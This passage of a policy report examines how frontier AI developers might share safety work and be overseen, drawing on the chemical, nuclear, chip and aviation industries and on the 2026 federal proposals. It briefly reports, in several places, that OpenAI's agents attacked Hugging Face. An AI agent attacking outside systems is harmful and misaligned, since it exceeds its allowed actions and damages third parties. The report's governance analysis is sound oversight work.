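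These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But vague commitments are hard to break, so they give rivals little idea of what to expect. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

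Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace for the industry and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

The argument about rivals is reasonable. In the repeated game, a developer that shares while its rival withholds gets nothing, and a company that pauses alone may likewise bear the whole burden of making the industry safer. Askell and colleagues similarly listed losing little by cooperating alone among their conditions for cooperation.

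If every company agreed to pause only when it had a significant lead over all the others, at most one would have to stop, and in a close race none would. Each company would also have to judge its own lead, and would have an incentive to underestimate it. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

A developer could instead promise to pause if its competitors did the same, provided that it could check whether they had stopped.

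Anthropic changed its policy openly, whereas the repeated game describes secret cheating. The original pledge may also have been sincere, since a company can mean what it promises and still change its mind when keeping the promise becomes too burdensome. But a rival deciding whether to slow down faces much the same problem in either case, because it cannot rely on the pledge lasting.

### What should a developer trust?

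A developer may trust a rival because it believes the rival means well, considers the rival competent, or expects to find out if something goes wrong. These beliefs rest on different evidence, and a developer can hold one without the others.

Trust in a partner's good intentions is valuable when it exists. In *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2015) combined 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships. They found that trust in a partner's integrity was about ten times as effective as trust in its competence at reducing the costs of working together, such as bargaining, monitoring and settling disputes.

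But this finding shows what happens when companies trust each other, not whether their trust is justified. A developer that wrongly trusted a rival would also save money on monitoring, at least for a while. Goodwill is fragile too. Connelly and colleagues explain that people tend to treat a single dishonest act as proof of bad character but may excuse one poor performance by a capable partner. A consortium that cannot tell mistakes from deception therefore risks losing goodwill even when nobody has cheated.

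Competence is easier to test. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, each could judge the quality of the other's work. But competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. OpenAI's researchers could evaluate a rival's models carefully, yet a year later the company failed to stop its own agents from attacking Hugging Face. A developer might reasonably rely on a rival's test results but not on its security.

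The evidence most supports relying on the ability to check whether a rival is cooperating. A developer that can check needs to know only that cheating would soon be discovered and leave the rival worse off, not why the rival cooperates. Trust based on a partner's incentives can also work well. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, which combines 60 studies, finds that this kind of trust improves performance, partly through the exchange of information between organisations.

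AI developers do not yet have much ability to check each other. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. This is one researcher's judgement, but it is consistent with how little the White House study could confirm. Under Rost's useful test, a company is accountable only if someone can see what it does, require it to explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation is not good enough.

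Withheld findings are especially hard to detect. If a developer discovers a jailbreak and says nothing, its rivals don't know there is anything to ask for. They may learn of the jailbreak only when an attacker uses it against them, and may never find out that another company knew. In the repeated game, this could make *k* so large that no realistic penalty would work.

An embedded evaluator could compare a developer's internal incident records with the warnings the developer sent to other members, and report any missing warning without revealing the rest of the records. This would also let the developer explain an honest delay before its rivals assumed bad faith.

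Goodwill and a secure channel may be enough for sharing warnings about a common attacker. Checks matter most when a developer could gain by breaking a promise, such as a promise to report an embarrassing fault or delay a profitable release. Developers also have the most reason in these cases to refuse the access that checking requires.

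## What happened when other industries shared safety work or policed themselves?

Other industries have policed themselves best when someone could see what each member was doing and an outside body could act against members that refused to improve. American nuclear utilities had both after 1979, and their plants became safer. In the 1990s, members of the chemical industry's safety programme assessed themselves and faced no real penalty, and they cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Computer-chip makers and airlines also learned to share with rivals, the chip makers with public money and the airlines with rules that protected people who reported mistakes.

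### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's voluntary programme for safety and the environment. It began in Canada in 1985, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at how other industries had handled disasters. The year before, a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created its own version in 1989.

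The chemical industry badly needed to improve its image. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless company could damage the reputation of all the others.

The association led the programme and required every member to adopt it. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices, and they shared advice at workshops. But the codes did not set targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

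The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time of the study. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": it relied on embarrassment at industry meetings, and later began to offer help to companies that were slow to follow the codes.

King and Lenox tested whether industry self-regulation worked without formal sanctions. They used the pollution reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far above or below that level it was.

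The companies that joined tended to be large, well known, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990, their scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, so they were cautious about saying the programme made members worse. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

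The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

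Responsible Care may have done more for the industry's reputation than for safety. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed a self-regulatory institution. That benefits the companies without making anyone safer. King and Lenox make a similar point by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. Overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, whereas a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when the public objects, so a trade association can help its members by changing what people think.

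### Why the programme did better on accidents

Two later studies looked at pollution and accidents separately and reached opposite results. Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. Both studies tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on the outcome. The accident study used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but should not have directly affected accidents at a particular plant.

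*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds.

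A likely reason is that companies already want to avoid accidents, which can destroy their plants and injure their workers. They only need to learn how, and a trade association can teach them. Pollution mostly harms other people, so a company that reduces it bears the cost while others benefit. If this is right, a voluntary programme can spread knowledge that members want to use, but it can't make them do things they would rather avoid.

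The industry later made the programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it required all participants to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

King became more positive about Responsible Care after it began to change. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes newer research in which he and his colleagues found that participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Researchers still disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general, with some studies finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or even harmful (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado,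 2013).

### INPO and the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit that inspects and grades every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. The country's utilities created it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and after a presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. One of INPO's first directors admitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had confused safety with obeying regulations.

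*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed. The title refers to the utilities, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Rees calls INPO's approach "communitarian regulation", in which the members of an industry hold each other to common standards.

INPO's former head James Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists "mandatory membership", an ultimatum and the strong leadership of William Lee of Duke Power among the reasons INPO worked. Some utilities challenged INPO during its first five years. According to Wallace (2011), senior executives responded by reviewing the organisation and giving it more authority.

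Utility executives sit on INPO's board, but its chief executive comes from outside the industry. That was still true when the NRC's *Special plenary session transcript* (2026) recorded an admiral, Bob Willard, introducing himself as INPO's president.

### How INPO inspects and grades plants

In 2010, 26 American utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about twenty people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more weeks reviewing its findings. About a third of the team were permanent INPO staff. The rest were on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected, and could take good ideas back to their own plants.

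INPO had a budget of $99 million and about 400 staff, whom it paid salaries comparable to the industry's. Each utility contributed according to the number of reactors it owned. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue would have funded INPO for about eleven days.

INPO shares useful lessons from its inspections with all its members but removes the plant's name. Once a year, though, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the conference-wide dinner, INPO names only the plants that received a 1.

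Nuclear utility executives take the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. One told Claims Journal (2010) that when the head of INPO calls, you call back immediately. Other utilities may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant because they know its failure would hurt them too.

The Deepwater Horizon commission explains that low grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can see the grades and charges lower premiums to plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere. None had done so by the time of the commission's report, and the insurer's board would probably have considered withdrawing coverage from any that tried.

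INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. INPO has no statutory power over utilities, whereas FINRA can discipline brokers under American securities law. The NRC has statutory power over utilities and can order a plant to shut down.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania became the best-known test of INPO's influence. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

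INPO had found signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive because the company's managers had been so defensive. The grade improved to 4 after an inspection in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been asleep on duty. The company's investigation later collected claims that operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room.

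Accounts differ on how much INPO contributed to the shutdown. The Deepwater Horizon commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. In his letter, Pate credits six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They told the NRC what was happening after complaining to the company's managers without success. Pate wrote within a year of the shutdown and had no obvious reason to play down INPO's part, so his account is probably more reliable. The NRC (1988) blamed operators for being inattentive and managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

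The plant had therefore kept running for more than a year after INPO gave it the lowest grade, a 5. The commission says a 5 triggers a shutdown, but this plant shut down only when the regulator ordered it to.

INPO had more influence after the plant closed. It organised a panel of industry experts, which criticised the company's recovery efforts. When the company refused to let INPO see the material from its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave way. In his letter to the board, he concluded that the managers responsible for the failure were still in charge.

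Pate could not dismiss those managers, but he could inform people who had power over the company. He asked that copies of the letter go to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Several other senior executives lost their jobs.

### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

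American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after INPO's first three decades, and the commission reports that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It concludes that INPO "does appear to have helped".

It is hard to say how much difference INPO made. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, and the utilities had their own reasons to improve after Three Mile Island. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests, although its inspections and grades are a plausible way for it to have improved safety.

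### SEMATECH and the chip makers

Fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese manufacturers were taking much of their market. It aimed to make its members more competitive rather than safer, but it is relevant because they were rivals with valuable secrets. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, became its chief executive in 1988.

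The federal government contributed about $100 million a year to SEMATECH through the Defense Department, and the member companies matched it. Each company's dues depended on its semiconductor sales. SEMATECH could collect dues and choose projects, but it could not force a company to reveal how it made its chips.

Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, explain how the companies came to share. The consortium began with little agreement about what it should do. Some people and companies then contributed without asking for an immediate return. IBM and AT&T, for example, each provided a chip-manufacturing process. This encouraged others to reciprocate, and the members gradually turned their habits of cooperation into regular procedures.

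SEMATECH's members still held back their best manufacturing methods, so the consortium shifted towards improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. Better machines helped every member, and no company had to reveal how it used them. Members could leave if they no longer found the consortium worthwhile, and three of the fourteen had done so by 1993.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH made companies spend more on research, by committing them to work they would not have done alone, or allowed them to spend less, by saving them from repeating each other's work. They compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' total research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year.

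This fits the idea that sharing reduced duplication. It also weakens the case for public money, because companies that save so much should be willing to pay for the consortium themselves. SEMATECH continued without federal funding after 1996. The subsidy may still have helped at the start, when nobody knew whether rivals would share anything useful.

A similar fall in spending would be harder to interpret in a safety consortium. Developers might have stopped repeating each other's tests, or each might be leaving the work to the others.

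### ASIAS and the airlines

Airlines depend on the public's trust in flying, so an accident at one can hurt them all. They also depend on employees admitting mistakes. A pilot who reports a near miss can help other crews avoid a similar one, but may keep quiet if they could lose their licence for reporting it.

In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to learn from this kind of information. A board with government and industry leaders directs the programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses the airlines' confidential data.

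Airlines send MITRE reports from their staff and data from their flight recorders. MITRE combines the data from all the airlines with other sources, such as air traffic records. It removes identifying details and looks for patterns, such as an airport where many crews receive warnings that they are too close to the ground. The FAA and the industry can see the pattern without learning which airline had the problem. An airline can also compare its own record with the combined figures.

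Several rules stop the FAA from using voluntary data mainly to punish people:

- **Flight recorders.** Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use data from an approved flight-data programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.
- **Staff reports.** Employees who report a mistake through an approved programme usually avoid legal penalties. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate disregard for safety, or offences that involve drugs or alcohol.
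- **Public disclosure.** Federal law allows the FAA to protect voluntary safety information from public release if disclosure would discourage people from providing it.

ASIAS does not punish airlines that do badly in its comparisons, but the FAA can still inspect airlines separately and act on evidence it gathers in other ways. By the early 2020s, about forty airlines had joined, and they operate nearly all American commercial airline flights.

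The programme's effect on accidents is hard to measure because fatal airline accidents were already rare in the United States when it began, and aircraft, training and air traffic control were all improving. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had made progress but needed to do more to predict, prioritise and communicate risks.

Good data also does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from before the crash and found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport.

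### What made the difference

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | SEMATECH | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who led** | Trade association | Separate non-profit with an outside chief executive | Separate consortium with industry leaders | Joint government and industry board, with MITRE holding the data |
| **Authority** | Could expel members | Inspections and grades, with an insurer and a regulator behind it | Control of dues and projects | Agreements on data, with the FAA's separate powers behind them |
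| **What members shared** | Management advice | Inspection findings, staff and grades | Research and better equipment | Staff reports and flight data |
| **What happened to laggards** | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Peer pressure, higher premiums and sometimes a report to the NRC | They could leave | Private comparison with other airlines |
| **Measured result** | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | Better safety record, with no comparison group | Lower research spending | No clear separate effect on accidents |

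Informal leadership seems to have worked best at INPO, which could observe its members closely and had powerful organisations behind it. King and Lenox drew much the same conclusion when they compared INPO with Responsible Care. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough about a company, and are independent enough of it, to judge it fairly. These could be regulators, certifiers, or even journalists with good data.

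Outside power seems most necessary when members would lose by doing what the group asks. SEMATECH needed little enforcement because its members wanted its results. Four cases cannot prove this, and not all of them fit neatly. Responsible Care, for example, appears to have reduced accidents before certification became compulsory.

### How a regulator's threat supports cooperation

Governments can encourage companies to cooperate by threatening to regulate them if they do not. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe have threatened stricter rules to get companies to adopt voluntary programmes. Mexico offers a reward instead, letting companies certified as "clean" delay inspections and possible fines.

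A threat of new laws has a weakness, though, because it applies to the whole industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when self-regulation fails, the industry often bears the consequences rather than the company that caused the failure. A company can therefore free-ride on its rivals' efforts to prevent new laws, just as it can free-ride on their safety work.

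The threat to the whole industry helps to explain why the utilities founded INPO. The NRC could also close a single plant, such as Peach Bottom, and leave the others running. This gave each utility a reason to listen to INPO afterwards, because it added a penalty for cheating in the repeated game.

Governments sometimes mistakenly treat voluntary action as a replacement for their own oversight. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. Electric utilities similarly persuaded regulators to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

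An industry body can also weaken the regulator that should back it. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter rules. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", and the Interior Department had adopted many of them as regulations. INPO avoids this conflict by not advocating for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's policy against lobbying is sensible for the same reason.

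### Could AI developers copy these arrangements?

The small number of leading developers is one clear advantage for AI. A hub could get to know six companies well, and their chief executives could easily meet as a group. King and Lenox list the small number of utilities among the reasons for INPO's success. But INPO covered every commercial nuclear plant in the US, whereas xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members could reasonably object to strict inspections that their competitors avoid.

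AI developers also compete much more directly than the utilities did. Ellis explains that utilities served different regions, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. Utilities could inspect each other's plants without helping a rival, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not exchange inspectors as safely.

Developers could follow SEMATECH's example and get around some of this secrecy by working together on things they all use but do not compete over, such as testing software or data-centre security. This would be less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe, because the company that built it holds the most important evidence.

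ASIAS is a better model for sharing that evidence because MITRE already pools incident reports from many companies, as a neutral AI hub would have to. METR's access to both Anthropic and OpenAI is a small step in this direction, though METR does not yet pool their records. AI incidents would be harder to anonymise than events from millions of similar flights, and developers would first need to agree on what to record. Like pilots, they would also need a promise that an honest report would not automatically lead to punishment.

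INPO can inspect a plant every two years because a reactor changes slowly, but AI models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview less than a year later. Inspections every two years would miss whole generations of models, so a hub would need continuous access or a right to inspect before each major release.

AI has not had an event that united its developers as Three Mile Island united the nuclear utilities. Amodei wanted the attack on Hugging Face to have this effect. But the utilities feared that another accident could end their business, while an AI developer may hope to win customers from a rival that has an accident. AI developers may have to be blamed collectively before they unite, since Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government already distrusted.

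The largest gap is that no single agency has the power over all frontier AI developers that a nuclear regulator has over utilities. A nuclear utility needs a government licence to operate, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists dependence on government permission among the conditions that the nuclear and oil industries share. California can enforce its law on published safety frameworks, and Australia plans a regulator of its own, but neither could do across the whole AI industry what the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

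An AI consortium could still use a letter as Pate did. Members could agree that the hub may report a serious unsolved problem to a developer's board, insurers, major customers and any regulator with power over it. Each could put pressure on the developer, though none could be sure of stopping a release. Developers would have to accept this before they knew which of them would be reported first.

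## What would a formal mandate add?

A formal mandate would let a hub bind developers that would rather stay out. Members can already sign a contract that lets their hub inspect them, publish what it finds and expel them, but a developer can avoid this by not signing. Brokers in the United States, by contrast, cannot do most of their business without joining FINRA, the private body that oversees them. In June and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each proposed a federal role in testing AI models, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to block a release. The US Constitution also limits how much power to block releases Congress can give to a private body.

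### What a contract can do, and what needs a law

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies currently give outside evaluators access to unreleased models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator with a right to inspect would not need to make the kind of concessions METR made to developers in 2026, and could publish a harsh report without losing access.

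Members of a consortium could create that right by contract. Other powers are harder to create without a law.

| Power | What it changes | What a members' contract can do | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory membership** | Developers cannot avoid the rules by staying out | Make members give notice before they leave | Make membership a condition of doing business |
| **Right to inspect** | The hub no longer depends on permission for each visit | Open members' models, records and staff to the hub | Reach non-members, or demand evidence from other companies |
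| **Power to publish** | Developers cannot bury bad results | Give up members' right to veto findings | Publish confidential findings about developers that never agreed |
| **Power to fine or exclude** | Breaking a rule costs money or business | Set payments for a breach and expel members | Impose fines as punishment, or shut a developer out of the market |
| **Protection for those who report** | Companies and employees risk less by being honest | Promise not to punish employees or sue them for reporting | Keep reports out of court and public records, and protect employees at every company |

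Contractual fines may not be enforceable in American courts. These courts will usually enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its main purpose is to punish. A consortium would therefore have to base the fine on the harm that withholding a warning would cause, which is hard to estimate in advance.

Expulsion hurts a member only as much as the member values what the group provides. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose its rivals' warnings but could still sell its models. Expulsion would close a developer's business only if a government made membership, or the hub's approval, a condition of something the developer needs, such as access to the American market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using the supply of advanced chips instead, so that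 only developers that submit to oversight could gather enough computing power to train a frontier model.

### How FINRA works

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms.

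Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress amended the Act in 1938 so that associations of brokers could register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and police their own members. A registered association must enforce the securities laws as well as its own rules. If it fails, the SEC can suspend or revoke its registration.

The Act requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general brokerage. Until 1983 a firm could choose direct SEC supervision instead, but Congress removed that option. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can now avoid them only by giving up most of its business.

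FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has the final say. FINRA files each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it if it is consistent with the Act. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to decide or to open a longer review, which can take the total to 240 days. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them later. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

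FINRA examines firms regularly, and more often if it considers them risky. Its staff can demand records and testimony from any member firm or broker, and FINRA can bar brokers from the industry if they refuse to answer. An AI consortium without this power could ask a developer whether it had hidden a dangerous test result, but could do little if the developer did not reply.

If FINRA's enforcement staff believe a firm has broken a rule, they bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but cannot increase it. An appeal to the SEC automatically pauses a fine or suspension, but not an expulsion.

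FINRA's power depends heavily on controlling who may work as a broker. In 2011 a federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Brokers who want to stay in the industry still have to pay, because FINRA can suspend them if they don't, but someone who leaves for good may never pay.

The SEC also enforces the securities laws directly, so a firm that benefits from a lenient FINRA examiner can still face action from the SEC.

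### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He wants independent members to hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

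The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above set thresholds as "Frontier-class". The developer would then submit the model to be tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

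At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. That wording sets no minimum, so a developer could submit a model the day before launch and still comply. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could offer a frontier model in the United States only after it passed them. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

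He does not explain who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Without one, companies could prolong the voluntary stage by continuing to dispute the tests. The proposal attracted unusually broad support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology. It later led to the plan for SAFA, which left out the federal oversight.

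### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei had gone further a month earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a model's release. Testing would be compulsory from the start and would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests.

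At the same time, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator to read its unredacted risk report and publish a review. Companies that failed to test their models or report incidents would face fines that rose with their worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

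The power to block is narrower than the comparison with aviation suggests. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes an agency that could stop a release immediately "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework gives a range of options for this power and leaves room for policymakers to begin with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding by the developer or its evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, not on its own view of the danger. Under another, it would have to ask a court to impose the remedy.

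### OpenAI's position

OpenAI wants compulsory federal evaluation but no federal veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, would give the task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that already tests some models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

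OpenAI's blueprint would still put pressure on a developer that ignored CAISI. Federal agencies could use only frontier systems that had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and companies would remain liable for severe harm. Large developers would also need an independent audit every year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, argues that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If CAISI were underfunded, developers could release models that nobody had fully tested. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold up every new model by not finishing its evaluation.

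OpenAI's tone became more urgent after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that industry standards would complement federal rules, not replace them. But he referred readers to the June blueprint for details and did not withdraw the blueprint's opposition to a federal veto.

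| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies for national security | Private evaluators or a government agency | CAISI, a government office |
| **When testing becomes compulsory** | After a voluntary stage of unspecified length | As soon as the law takes effect, or within six months for outside evaluation | Once CAISI has the capacity |
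| **What happens after a bad result** | In the compulsory stage, the developer cannot release the model in the US | The agency could seek fines, block new releases or restrict existing models | The developer decides, and publishes its reasons |

All three plans would give an outside body a right to see a model before the public does. They differ most on what should happen when a developer disagrees with the testers. OpenAI's plan would then produce only information, whereas the other two could also produce an order to stop.

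### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

A law based on Hassabis's plan would have to comply with the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule against giving private parties unsupervised government power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those who made the rules could have interests opposed to those of the people bound by them. A law that forced smaller developers to obey whatever Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed would have much the same defect.

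Congress changed the coal law so that boards of producers could propose prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). In 2025 the Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that this kind of supervision can be light. The case concerned a private company that calculates figures for a federal telephone subsidy. The challengers complained that the government rubber-stamped the company's work, but the Court held it was enough that nothing took effect without the FCC's approval.

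An AI standards body could therefore draft safety rules for an agency to approve. Case law is less settled on whether a private body can also enforce such rules, and two recent disputes show why.

**FINRA.** Courts had accepted broker self-regulation since the 1950s because the SEC reviewed both rules and penalties. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, then challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before any government official reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not stop FINRA from holding its hearing. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

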